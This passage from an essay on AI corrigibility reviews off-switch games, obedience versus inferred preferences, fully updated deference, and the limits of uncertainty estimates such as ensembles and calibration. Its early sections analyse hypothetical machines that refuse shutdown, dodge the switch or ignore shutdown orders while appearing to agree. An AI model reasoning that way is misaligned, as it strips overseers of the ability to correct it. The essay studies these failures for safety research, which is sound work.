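Hard-coding helps only while the machine can't avoid the switch. If there is a route to the risky plan on which nobody can order a shutdown, the faulty machine takes it, because it assumes a small probability, below 1%, that people will give the wrong order. Carey also tries rewarding shutdown but, as Soares and colleagues had found, too large a reward makes even the working machines shut down. A reward equal to what the machine would have received by carrying on works if the detour leaves the machine slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the machine slightly better off,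 for instance because the machine can reuse the switch's hardware.

Carey chose the numbers, and the negative average depends on them. If the possible loss were below 29 instead of 50, the human would gain on average, even with the faulty machines included. But the faulty machine would refuse to shut down whatever the size of the loss, because the same action is best under every hypothesis it considers.

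Carey argues that a shutdown button is there for occasions when something else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the designers having avoided every critical error in the machine's starting probabilities, its reward function or its way of classifying actions. This is a fair requirement, and it answers the objection that any safety method fails if somebody programs it wrongly. To meet it through uncertainty, designers would have to make the machine uncertain about every part of its objective that might be mistaken, including the sign in a formula.

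### Obeying orders or acting on inferred preferences

Carey was partly replying to *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which examines when a robot should follow orders. In the paper's model, a human orders an action in every round, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The human knows how much each feature of an action matters to her, but the robot has to infer this from her orders, which are sometimes mistaken.

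If the robot's model of the human is right, it does at least as well on average by acting on its best estimate of her preferences as by obeying her, and strictly better unless she is perfectly rational. Any single order may be a mistake, but the robot can combine many orders, and the mistakes average out. In the long run it follows only the orders that are best for her. When the human makes more mistakes, the robot eventually gains more from acting independently, but it takes longer to learn from her.

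These results change when the model is wrong, and Milli and colleagues find that some errors are much worse than others. If a robot uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the set of preferences that makes the human's past orders most probable, misjudging how error-prone she is doesn't change its ranking of actions. The mistake only makes all her preferences look stronger or weaker by the same factor. But it can change the ranking for the theoretically optimal robot, which averages over all the preferences it considers possible.

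Errors about which features matter are more serious. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, with 10 actions and 10 features, a robot that lacked some of the features disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the right ones, but still eventually reached the best possible result. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards models that are too complex. This advice is useful, but designers must still leave something out because, as Carey points out, reasoning over every possible world and set of values is intractable.

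Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to notice missing features. A robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate will follow the first order it receives as long as some set of preferences would make that order the best one. So the robot begins with a trial period, ten rounds in their experiment, in which it always obeys and checks whether any preferences it can represent would explain each order. For example, a coffee robot whose model includes only strength, and assumes that people want either the strongest or the weakest coffee available, can't explain an order for medium. If there are too many such orders, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and obeys from then on. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and barely worsened them when none were.

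Carey replies with an example of a machine that passes the test and is still dangerous. The machine can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same label. The human always orders the good action, so the machine predicts every order correctly and passes. From then on, it performs the bad action whenever it tries to do what she wants. If the good action is shutting down, the machine can ignore shutdown orders forever while its records show complete agreement with her.

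### From behaviour to preferences

People rarely state their preferences in full, so a machine has to infer them from what people do, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to behaviour. One such assumption is that people always choose the best action. Another, called Boltzmann rationality, is that they usually do, and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The off-switch game uses it to model fallible humans. Both assumptions are approximations.

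A learner's wrong assumption about a person can do more damage than the person's own irrationality. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares a learner that knows what kind of mistakes a simulated person makes with one that always assumes Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a distant one. The second learner assumes she saw both and infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

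Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors a learner can tolerate under each standard assumption about how people choose. A learner that assumes perfect choices tolerates no errors, while one that assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about how error-prone people are and still rank all courses of action correctly, which agrees with what Milli and colleagues found. None of the standard assumptions tolerates an error about how the world responds to actions or about the discount rate, which is how much less people value a reward the later it comes.

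Those results required the inferred preferences to match exactly, so they left open whether a small error in the assumption might cause only a small error in the inferred preferences. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this isn't guaranteed. It measures the distance between two sets of preferences on a scale where 0 means that both rank all courses of action in the same order, 1 means opposite orders, and 0.5 means the two are roughly unrelated. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or how the world works, the preferences it infers aren't guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true ones.

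They explain the discount rate with a journey that a person can make directly or through a halfway point. Starting from any set of preferences, they add 900 to the value of the first leg of the longer route and subtract 1,000 from the second. Someone who values a reward one step later at 0.90 of its worth behaves as before, because 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 is zero, so her behaviour can't reveal which set of preferences she has. But for someone who uses 0.91, the longer route is now 10 points worse, which may change the choice. Since the amounts can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny difference in the rate can outweigh everything else.

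Their other example involves a slippery grid. When a person steers right, she moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. Suppose she loses 1 for every straight move and gains 2 for every diagonal one. Steering right is worth 1 to her on average, so she does it. A machine that thinks the grid isn't slippery sees her steer right and infers that she likes moving straight right. If it later moves her straight right itself, she loses 1 at every step.

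These are worst-case results, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single strange pair of preferences can break the guarantee. Few people have preferences as odd as loving diagonals and hating straight lines. A machine that assumes preferences are simple might rule these out and do much better, as long as it doesn't also rule out the true preferences.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that an arbitrarily small error about behaviour can produce a very large error about preferences, but their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the learner happens to observe, which is unlikely to occur naturally. Under two further conditions they prove that

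average squared error in the inferred preferences ≤ (2/c) × average error in the assumed behaviour

where the error in behaviour is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first condition is that the observed behaviour fits only one set of preferences. The second, strong log-concavity, is a technical condition with strength c. Roughly, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more valuable to her.

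The researchers tested the relationship in small grids and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Ten people played, and they tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The learner's model of the players at first assumed near-perfect play. As the researchers moved the model closer to how these people really played, the learner's error about their goal shrank steadily.

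The two teams seem to disagree about the discount rate, since Hong and colleagues show that a small error in it causes only a small error in behaviour, and so in the inferred preferences. The difference comes mainly from Hong and colleagues' first condition, that behaviour fits only one set of preferences, which rules out the matching pairs that Skalse and Abate rely on. Skalse and Abate object that this condition fails in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by the numerical difference between preferences, because two sets can be numerically close and still rank everything in opposite orders.

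The experiments are encouraging, but they test a narrower problem than learning the goals of a general assistant. In Lunar Lander the learner had to infer only the horizontal position of the landing pad, and the true position was always among its candidates. The tests show that a learner can cope with clumsy behaviour when it already knows what kind of thing people want. They don't cover a learner that lacks the right kind of goal, which was the problem with missing features. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically wrong result without knowing it.

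### Fully updated deference

Even a machine that starts very uncertain should become less so as it learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that this undermines the case for deference, because a machine that has learned all it expects to learn from people has no further reason to let them decide. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the problem and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell.

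In the post's example, a powerful machine thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The machine infers that blue paperclips were wrong. If it now picks one of the other two goals, it has an even chance of being right, and if it makes half of each, it gets half the possible value. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they actually want, so it should accept shutdown if it expects them to achieve more than half the possible value. With a million remaining hypotheses instead of two, people would need to achieve only a tiny fraction of that value, which makes the case for accepting shutdown stronger.

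Yudkowsky objects that the machine can also refuse to be switched off, find out which of the two goals is right, and then pursue it. By its own estimate, this beats every other option because it gets nearly all the value instead of half. If the machine can foresee that it will know enough later, it has a reason to resist even before it finishes learning.

Designers can't easily avoid this problem by making the machine believe that it will never learn more from people. The machine would then also believe that people's use of the switch carries no information about the goal. It would simply pursue the average of its hypotheses, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted.

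Russell replies in the exchange that staying on to observe is itself an action, and that in the off-switch game a machine proposes any action it isn't certain the human will allow. He thinks the machine should ask first if observing uses scarce resources or blocks a railway line, and he sees no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. His argument works for a single decision with a rational human but is less convincing when the machine has many decisions ahead, as in the 100-round version of the game.

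Russell also argues that the paperclip example absurdly assumes that the machine starts by giving zero probability to everything except three kinds of office supplies. A sensible machine, he says, would start with a broad range of hypotheses and gradually converge on the right one. Even if it had ruled out the exact truth, it might settle on a hypothesis close enough to give people 99.9% of the value they could have had, which is probably far more than they would get without the machine.

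A more general reply is that a machine will resist shutdown only when it has strong grounds for thinking that shutdown would be bad for people by their own standards, provided that its hypotheses include their true preferences and it reasons correctly from good evidence. If its resistance does harm people, there must be some other fault, such as a bug, poor evidence, or a set of hypotheses that doesn't include the truth. On this view, the danger comes from misspecification rather than from learning. Competition might make misspecification worse if developers select machines more for how effectively they act than for how accurate their beliefs are.

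This reply is right about where the danger comes from, but it doesn't show that deference works as a safeguard. People want an off switch largely because they might have given the machine the wrong set of hypotheses, and the reply assumes they didn't. Greater intelligence won't necessarily help either. A smarter machine will make fewer factual mistakes, but it will still infer goals from human behaviour using the rule its designers gave it. If that rule is wrong, the machine has no reason to regard the resulting goals as mistaken.

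Yudkowsky expects that any rule for learning human values that anyone can currently write down would end far from what people really want. He accepts that looking for one is some progress, because such a rule is probably much simpler than the values themselves. But he thinks even a perfect rule would produce a machine that does the right thing and still can't be corrected, since for such a machine "it's never the best course of action to let yourself be shut down". If the designers had left out a line of code, it wouldn't let them put the line back. Astral Codex Ten concludes that Yudkowsky and Russell mainly disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct. Berk's theorem and Carey's example show that it could, but not how likely this is for a machine with a broad set of hypotheses, which is the kind Russell has in mind.

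Deference might still give researchers time to improve their models of human behaviour. A machine with a lot left to learn has reason to consult people, and if it is too weak to prevent a shutdown, it gains nothing by expecting to know more later. The protection would weaken as the machine became more capable and more certain, which is also when a mistake in its hypotheses would do the most harm.

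### Resolved doubt and missing hypotheses

A machine can become certain about what people want because it has learned their preferences correctly, or because their true preferences were never among the possibilities it considered. Learning them correctly is harmless, and is what an assistant is supposed to do. An assistant that has correctly learned that its owner always deletes newsletters has no need to ask about the next one. But an assistant that never considered its owner's true preferences may be just as certain, and may also stop asking.

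An observer who sees only the learner's degree of certainty can't tell which of these has happened. If the woman choosing between A and B really does pick A half the time, one of the learner's two hypotheses is true, and after 100 choices the learner typically favours it by about 5 billion to one. If she picks A 60% of the time, neither hypothesis is true, but the learner becomes equally confident in the same hypothesis after about 264 choices.

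The learner could do better by checking how well its most probable hypothesis fits the data, because Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another. If she picked A half the time, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would come up in about 6% of sets of 100 choices, so it would be only weak evidence against that hypothesis. A split at least as uneven as 240 to 160 would come up in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of 400 choices, and a learner that checked would have good reason to suspect that none of its hypotheses was true. Milli and colleagues' trial period is a check of this kind.

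Such checks can find only errors that make the machine's predictions less accurate. Carey's machine that confuses two actions predicts every order correctly. The machine on the slippery grid also correctly predicts that the woman will steer right every time. Even if its estimate of her behaviour were perfectly calibrated, the machine would still move her in the direction she dislikes.

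## What common uncertainty estimates can and cannot detect

The learners in those proofs keep an explicit list of hypotheses, with a probability for each. A neural network stores only its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large network has billions of them. In principle, a developer could calculate the probability of every setting of the weights, given the data, and average the predictions of all the settings. That calculation is infeasible for networks of useful size, so developers rely on estimates that take less computation.

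### How the estimates work

The uncertainty estimate that takes the least computation is the network's own output probability. A network that sorts emails into "delete" and "keep" first computes a score for each label. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Scores of 4 and 1 become e^4 ÷ (e^4 + e^1), or about 95%, for "delete" and 5% for "keep". One common measure of uncertainty is 100% minus the largest probability, here 5%. The probabilities always add up to 100% across the available labels, so they cannot show that neither label fits.

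A network that predicts a number, such as how much the owner would like an action, can have two outputs, a best guess μ and a variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation). Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives a standard training penalty for each example:

log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ²

where y is the right answer. The training data doesn't contain a right answer for σ². But if the guess is off by 3, the penalty is lowest when σ² is 9, so training raises the variance wherever the guesses are poor.

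An ensemble is several networks, typically five, with the same design and training data. Each network starts from different random weights, so each arrives at a different solution, usually about as good as the others. Developers average the networks' predictions and treat the disagreement among them as uncertainty. Five networks need five times the computation of one, both in training and in use.

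Monte Carlo dropout produces a similar spread of answers from one network. Dropout is a training technique that sets some of the network's internal signals to zero at random, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but for this estimate they leave it on, run the same input many times and measure how much the answers vary.

The Laplace approximation also uses a single trained network. It measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the weights move away from their trained values. The more sharply the fit worsens, the narrower the range of weights that would fit the data about as well. The method represents this range as a bell curve over the weights. For a single weight, the variance of the curve is 1/H, where H is the curvature of the fit at its best point. Developers then draw sets of weights from the curve and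 compare their predictions. Every training example adds to H, so 100 times as much data makes the variance roughly 100 times smaller.

### Splitting the variance

If every member of an ensemble gives a guess and a variance, the total variance splits exactly into two terms:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' guesses

Researchers usually call the average of the models' variances the aleatoric part and the variance of their predicted values the epistemic part. Suppose one model predicts that an action is worth 4, with a variance of 1, and another predicts 6, with a variance of 3. The aleatoric part is 2, the epistemic part is 1 and the total is 3. The same formula works for dropout and Laplace estimates, with each dropout run or Laplace draw counted as a model.

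Uncertainty about labels splits in a similar way. Suppose two models give an email an average probability of 50% for "delete". The uncertainty counts as aleatoric if both models assign 50%, and as epistemic if one assigns 100% and the other 0%. The usual measure of the epistemic part is mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability. Mutual information is zero bits in the first case and one bit in the second.

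The aleatoric term is how much noise the models predict, and the epistemic term is how much they disagree. Both depend only on the models' predictions, so neither measures how far those predictions are from the truth.

### Errors that all the models share

Suppose M models score the same action, and each is wrong by b + e. The bias b is the same for every model. The remainder e differs between models, averages zero and has variance s², and any two models' remainders have correlation ρ. When a developer subtracts one model's score from another's, b cancels, and the difference has variance 2s²(1 − ρ). The sample variance of the scores is half the average squared difference between pairs, so disagreement on average estimates

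s²(1 − ρ)

The expected squared error of the averaged score is

b² + s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

The bias adds to the error but not to the disagreement. Correlation increases the error and reduces the disagreement. Adding models shrinks only the last term, so even an infinitely large ensemble still has an expected squared error of b² + s²ρ. The table shows four cases with five models and s² = 1.

| Bias b | Correlation ρ | Disagreement (variance) | Squared error of the average |
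|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.84 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Disagreement among ensemble members overstates the error of their average prediction when their errors are independent, but greatly understates it when their errors are strongly correlated. Disagreement is also the same whether the members' shared bias is 0 or 2.

Five models might score an action 8.0, 8.1, 7.9, 8.0 and 8.0 when its true value is 3. The standard deviation of the scores is about 0.07, while the error is 5, about 70 times as large. If doing nothing is worth 6, a machine that treats the spread as its whole uncertainty calculates that the action is better by 2, or about 28 standard deviations. On a bell curve, the chance of being wrong by that much is less than one in 10^175. The machine therefore calculates that asking a human has practically no value. If asking has any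 downside, it acts without asking, and the result is 3 points worse than doing nothing.

The models are likely to share errors because they normally have the same design and learn from the same examples. If the people who rated those examples overlooked a side effect, all five models learn to overlook it. Similarly, a misspecified learner can become certain of something false because its hypotheses don't include the truth.

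### What ensembles leave out

*Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) distinguishes five sources of epistemic uncertainty. The examples in the table are invented.

| Source | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | Even the best model of the chosen type cannot match the truth | The model reads only subject lines, but the owner's choice depends on attachments |
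| Estimation bias | Training tends to miss the best available model in a consistent way | Training favours simple rules, so the model smooths over a rare exception |
| Data uncertainty | A different sample of data would have produced a different model | The training emails happen to come from a quiet month |
| Procedural uncertainty | Random choices in training affect the result | The network starts from different weights |
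| Distributional uncertainty | The model meets data unlike its training data | A notary writes for the first time |

An ordinary ensemble varies only the random choices in training, so its disagreement measures procedural uncertainty. To see what it misses, Jiménez and colleagues generated data from a known formula,

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise

where the noise has variance x⁴. Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, the curve goes through more than seven full waves with almost no noise. Beyond 0.4 it is smooth but increasingly noisy. A good estimate should therefore show mostly epistemic uncertainty on the left and mostly aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

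The ensemble failed to learn the waves on the left. Its members made similar mistakes there, so its epistemic estimate stayed low despite the errors. Its aleatoric estimate rose instead, even though the data there had hardly any noise. This happened because a network that consistently misses by 0.8 can reduce its training penalty by reporting a variance of 0.64, whether it misses because of noise or because it has learned the wrong curve.

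A machine that asks only when its epistemic estimate is high would go ahead without asking on the left side of this curve. A machine that used total variance would do better, because the total still includes the error even when it is attributed to the wrong part of the variance. But that works only if the training data exposes the error. If the raters were wrong, the model's guesses match their ratings and neither part of the variance grows.

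Jiménez and colleagues also measured how much of the spread an ensemble misses even without bias. They drew 20 fresh datasets from the formula and trained 10 networks on each. These 200 networks varied considerably more than an ensemble of 10 trained on a single dataset. The other methods they tested also gave estimates that were too low, including ensembles that train each member on a different resampling of the data. They found the same problems on a real dataset.

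They conclude that current epistemic estimates are suitable for high-stakes decisions only if developers acknowledge the limitations and users fully understand them. They advise developers to test for bias separately, combine several methods, and treat each estimate as a lower bound on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove. This is sensible advice for a machine that may ask a human, which should ask when disagreement is strong but not treat weak disagreement as permission to act. Combining methods helps less than it might seem, because an ensemble, a dropout estimate and a Laplace estimate trained on the same mistaken ratings will share the mistake.

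### Whether the two kinds can be separated

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) reject the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, they argue that the two terms cover too many different quantities. "Aleatoric", for example, can mean the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, or the uncertainty a model would have left after unlimited data, and these can differ. They propose starting from a decision and the loss each outcome would bring. Uncertainty is then the loss the model expects from its best available action, and the reducible part is the expected reduction in that loss from new information. The value of asking is a quantity of this kind, with the human's answer as the new information. But it is still calculated from the model's own beliefs, and the researchers stress that we can't judge from such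 numbers whether a model deserves trust without some check against reality.

Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as uncertainty that more training data can remove, and it is usually measured by mutual information. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition and this measure contradict each other. Young imagines a hidden coin that determines the right answer in one region, while all the training data comes from another region where the answers don't depend on the coin. By this measure, all the uncertainty about the coin is epistemic. Yet no amount of data from the training region reduces it, while one observation from the other region removes it completely.

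This supports one part of the argument for deference. An assistant that has watched its owner delete 10,000 newsletters may have learned nothing about whether she keeps contracts. Watching her delete another 10,000 wouldn't help, but asking her a single question would. Getting the assistant to detect this is difficult. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on many simulated versions of a slightly noisy form of the problem. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats (a unit of entropy) throughout. The ensembles' disagreement, which is used to estimate it, fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because all the networks learned the same correct answer, that the odds were even. The estimate of total uncertainty was right, but the method classified nearly all of it as noise that no question could resolve.

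Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, found that aleatoric and epistemic estimates are also hard to separate in practice. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested them on a mixture that was one-fifth photographs of house numbers. The two estimates rose together. When they discarded the most uncertain images to improve accuracy on the rest, the epistemic estimate worked worse than the aleatoric estimate and every other measure they tried. They also show that disagreement among M models can add at most log M to the entropy, or about 1.6 nats for five models, so very different degrees of unfamiliarity may produce similar estimates.

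### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Developers often use these estimates to detect inputs unlike the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that a network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only what distinguishes the two. If an airplane happens to have features that the network associates with dogs, the network will confidently label it a dog. Its output probability measures uncertainty about which label fits, assuming that one does.

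A network's uncertainty can also be high on ordinary photographs like those it was trained on, because some show several objects and so fit several labels. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty to distinguish these photographs from unfamiliar ones, they got an AUROC of only about 0.6.

The objection also applies to epistemic estimates. Unlimited familiar data would fully determine a network's weights and eliminate its epistemic uncertainty, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a Laplace approximation on the last layer of a network that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the estimate became worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and its performance approached that of a single network with no epistemic estimate.

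Adding a label for "anything else" helps only if the designers can guess what inputs the system will receive. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly gave bottles and cans that label but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

Aldomà and colleagues suggest separately estimating how plausible the input is, given the training data. In their test, using plausibility improved decisions about which images to discard, but they used its true value, which no deployed system would know. Li and colleagues found that models of the input distribution can become worse at detecting unfamiliar images as they fit the familiar ones better.

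Unfamiliarity and error both matter when a machine decides whether to ask, but for different reasons. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag a newsletter from a new sender, even though deleting it is probably fine. It might also miss a contract laid out like a newsletter, which would be disastrous to delete. The detector is still useful, because we have less reason to trust the machine's other estimates on inputs unlike those it learned from.

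### The case for using them anyway

An uncertainty estimate can be much too small and still be larger for riskier actions, which is enough to choose what to ask about. By the formula for shared error, if the bias is zero and the correlation is 0.8 for every action, the squared error of a five-model average is 4.2 times the disagreement. Disagreement then ranks the actions correctly, and a developer can use a record of past errors to find this factor and scale the estimate up. Both the ranking and the correction become unreliable when the bias or the correlation varies between actions, because disagreement doesn't reveal which actions have large shared errors.

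Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, defend common uncertainty estimates, provided that developers match the estimate to the task. They prove that a model allowed to decline some questions does best by declining those with the highest expected loss. Total uncertainty, calculated with the same loss, is the model's own estimate of this expected loss. For detecting unfamiliar images, they found that mutual information worked best, with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.87 across dropout, ensembles and the Laplace approximation.

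Hofman and colleagues' result seems to contradict that of Aldomà and colleagues, since both teams trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. The results may differ partly because the teams made different comparisons. Hofman and colleagues compared all the familiar images with all the unfamiliar ones, while Aldomà and colleagues matched images by overall uncertainty and looked for a further difference in the epistemic part. An AUROC of 0.87 can also mean many false alarms when most inputs are familiar. Hofman and colleagues warn that their result may depend on the kind of unfamiliarity, and that their method needs reasonably faithful estimates to begin with.

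Total uncertainty is the better default for deciding when to abstain. Experiments by Jiménez and colleagues and by Young support this, because in both, real ignorance was counted as noise when uncertainty was split into the two. A system that uses total uncertainty will, however, ask some needless questions about things the owner doesn't know either, such as whether a parcel will go missing.

Another defence is that designers can build in uncertainty about whatever the data doesn't cover. They do this with a prior over functions, an assumption made before training about how widely the right answers may vary and how similar they are for similar inputs. Suppose the prior variance is τ² everywhere and the model has seen one exact answer. If the answers to that input and a new one have correlation k, the remaining variance at the new input is

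τ²(1 − k²)

The predicted variance is about 2% of the prior variance for a close neighbour with k = 0.99, and 99% for a distant input with k = 0.1. The model's uncertainty therefore grows with distance from the data, even where it has never made a mistake. Young notes that an ensemble can reproduce this behaviour if its members start as random draws from the prior and training keeps them anchored to it.

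Ordinary ensembles lack that anchoring. In a simple linear model with more weights than examples, Young shows that the members' disagreement depends on the size of their random starting weights. Doubling that size quadruples the reported variance, even with the same data. Disagreement can also be too large, so it isn't a guaranteed lower bound.

A good prior would correct this, but someone has to choose it, and Jiménez and colleagues consider the choice quite arbitrary for large networks. The prior also needs a sensible measure of which inputs are similar. A measure that a network learns from its training task can miss obvious differences. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network's internal features for dogs overlapped so heavily with those for cats that a detector based on distance from the training data scored an AUROC of 0.537,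 barely better than guessing.

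## Experiments with unfamiliar data and larger networks

Common uncertainty estimates have blind spots, but they could still be good enough if they rose whenever a network made mistakes more often. Researchers usually check this by training a network on one set of pictures and testing it on altered ones. Pictures work well for this because the right answers stay known after the change, just as a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog.

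### Overconfidence on familiar pictures

Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.05. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence was far above its accuracy, and its ECE was 0.17. Adding layers to a single design, or widening its layers, also reduced mistakes but worsened calibration.

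A likely cause is the penalty that networks minimise in training, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they give to the right label. Once a network gets nearly every training picture right, it can still lower the penalty by raising that probability. Raising it from 90% to 99% cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. This does no harm on the training pictures, but the network becomes just as confident about new pictures, many of which it gets wrong. In one training run, the error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

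Guo and colleagues found a simple repair, temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by one number T before the softmax. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together without changing which label comes first, so accuracy stays the same. Developers choose T using labelled pictures kept out of training. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013, but it assumes that the pictures used to choose T come from the same distribution as the ones the network will later classify.

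### Corrupted pictures

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues dropped that assumption. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs in 1,000 categories, then tested them on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each. The table shows the ECE for four of their methods at the median of the corrupted test sets and at the 75th percentile, which a quarter of the sets matched or exceeded.

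| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The ECE rose for every method as the corruption grew stronger, which shows that confidence did not fall in step with accuracy. Ensembles did best. Their members agree on pictures like the training ones but respond differently to a badly blurred one, and averaging their answers lowers the confidence. Doubling the number of filters in a single network gave no such benefit, so the ensembles' advantage doesn't come just from having more weights. Most of the ensembles' gain came with the first five members.

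The advantage was smaller on other kinds of data. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to predict clicks on advertisements, then randomly replaced some of each advertisement's information. The ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, no better than the single network's 0.097, and temperature scaling made calibration worse, at 0.113. In another test, networks were trained to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA, then tested on a mixture that included 60 other classes. Ensembles did best, but less than 65% of the predictions they made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

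Uncertainty tends to rise when the data change, but more slowly than error. A machine that asks for human input whenever its confidence drops below a fixed threshold would ask more often in unfamiliar conditions, but not often enough to keep up with the increase in its errors.

### Why recalibration doesn't carry over

Suppose an email assistant's score for "delete" is typically 4 points above its score for "keep". The softmax turns a gap of 4 into 98% confidence. The assistant is right only 88% of the time on familiar emails, so its developer sets the temperature T to 2. This halves the gap and lowers the confidence to 88%, which matches the assistant's accuracy.

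The owner then changes jobs and starts receiving a different kind of email. The typical gap falls to 3, which the same T turns into 82% confidence, but the assistant is right only 60% of the time. To calibrate it on these emails, the developer would need a T of about 7.4, which they can't work out from the familiar emails. They could find it by labelling some of the new emails, but they would have to know that those emails were coming.

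Temperature scaling also can't create a confidence ranking that the network lacks. If a strange email produces as large a gap as a routine one, the two still have equal confidence after scaling.

### Whether the 2019 ordering still holds

In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still call ensembles of separately trained networks the gold standard. They also rate some methods that need only one pass through a single network as top-tier at detecting unfamiliar inputs. These methods measure how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal features. Such distances can fail badly, as they did when Li and colleagues showed dogs to a network trained on cats. The survey's ratings summarize published work qualitatively, which is weaker evidence than a single experiment that runs every method under the same conditions.

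Manchingal (2025) reports in *Epistemic Deep Learning* that random-set networks beat traditional approaches on robustness and on detecting unfamiliar data. These networks assign belief to sets of labels as well as to single labels, so they can put weight on "cat or dog" without dividing it between the two. Manchingal also criticizes researchers for measuring uncertainty differently for each kind of method, which makes systematic comparison difficult.

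The ranking can also depend on the dataset. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) compared five methods on three image datasets, averaging over many network and training-set sizes. The best method for detecting unfamiliar images was different on each dataset. Ensembles are still the safest default, but the evidence that they perform best is stronger for calibration on corrupted images than for detecting inputs that fit none of the labels.

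### Larger networks are often better calibrated

Guo and colleagues' results suggested that networks would become more overconfident as they grew. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 180 image models from 16 families. The newest designs were more accurate and better calibrated than older ones. They included the Vision Transformer, which processes images with an architecture first developed for language.

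Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated on familiar pictures. On shifted pictures, larger models were better calibrated. The shifted sets included corrupted photographs, drawings and sculptures of familiar objects, and photographs chosen because an older network did poorly on them.

More training data doesn't seem to explain the differences between families. In one model, increasing the pictures used in the first stage of training from 1.3 million to 300 million left the ECE on familiar pictures between 0.018 and 0.019 after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters more. They also found that the designs that were best calibrated on familiar pictures tended to be best calibrated on shifted ones. Ovadia and colleagues found no such link, but they compared ways of estimating uncertainty within a given network design rather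 than comparing designs.

This is good evidence that size doesn't inevitably make a network overconfident. But every shifted picture still showed something the models had a label for, so these tests don't cover inputs that fit none of the labels.

### Disagreement shrinks as networks grow

Minderer and colleagues measured whether a model's overall confidence matched its accuracy. Researchers who measured only epistemic uncertainty found a much less encouraging trend.

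In theory, a larger model should have more epistemic uncertainty, because it can fit the same data in more ways. Fellaji and colleagues give the formula for a simple linear model with k weights, n training examples and uncorrelated inputs:

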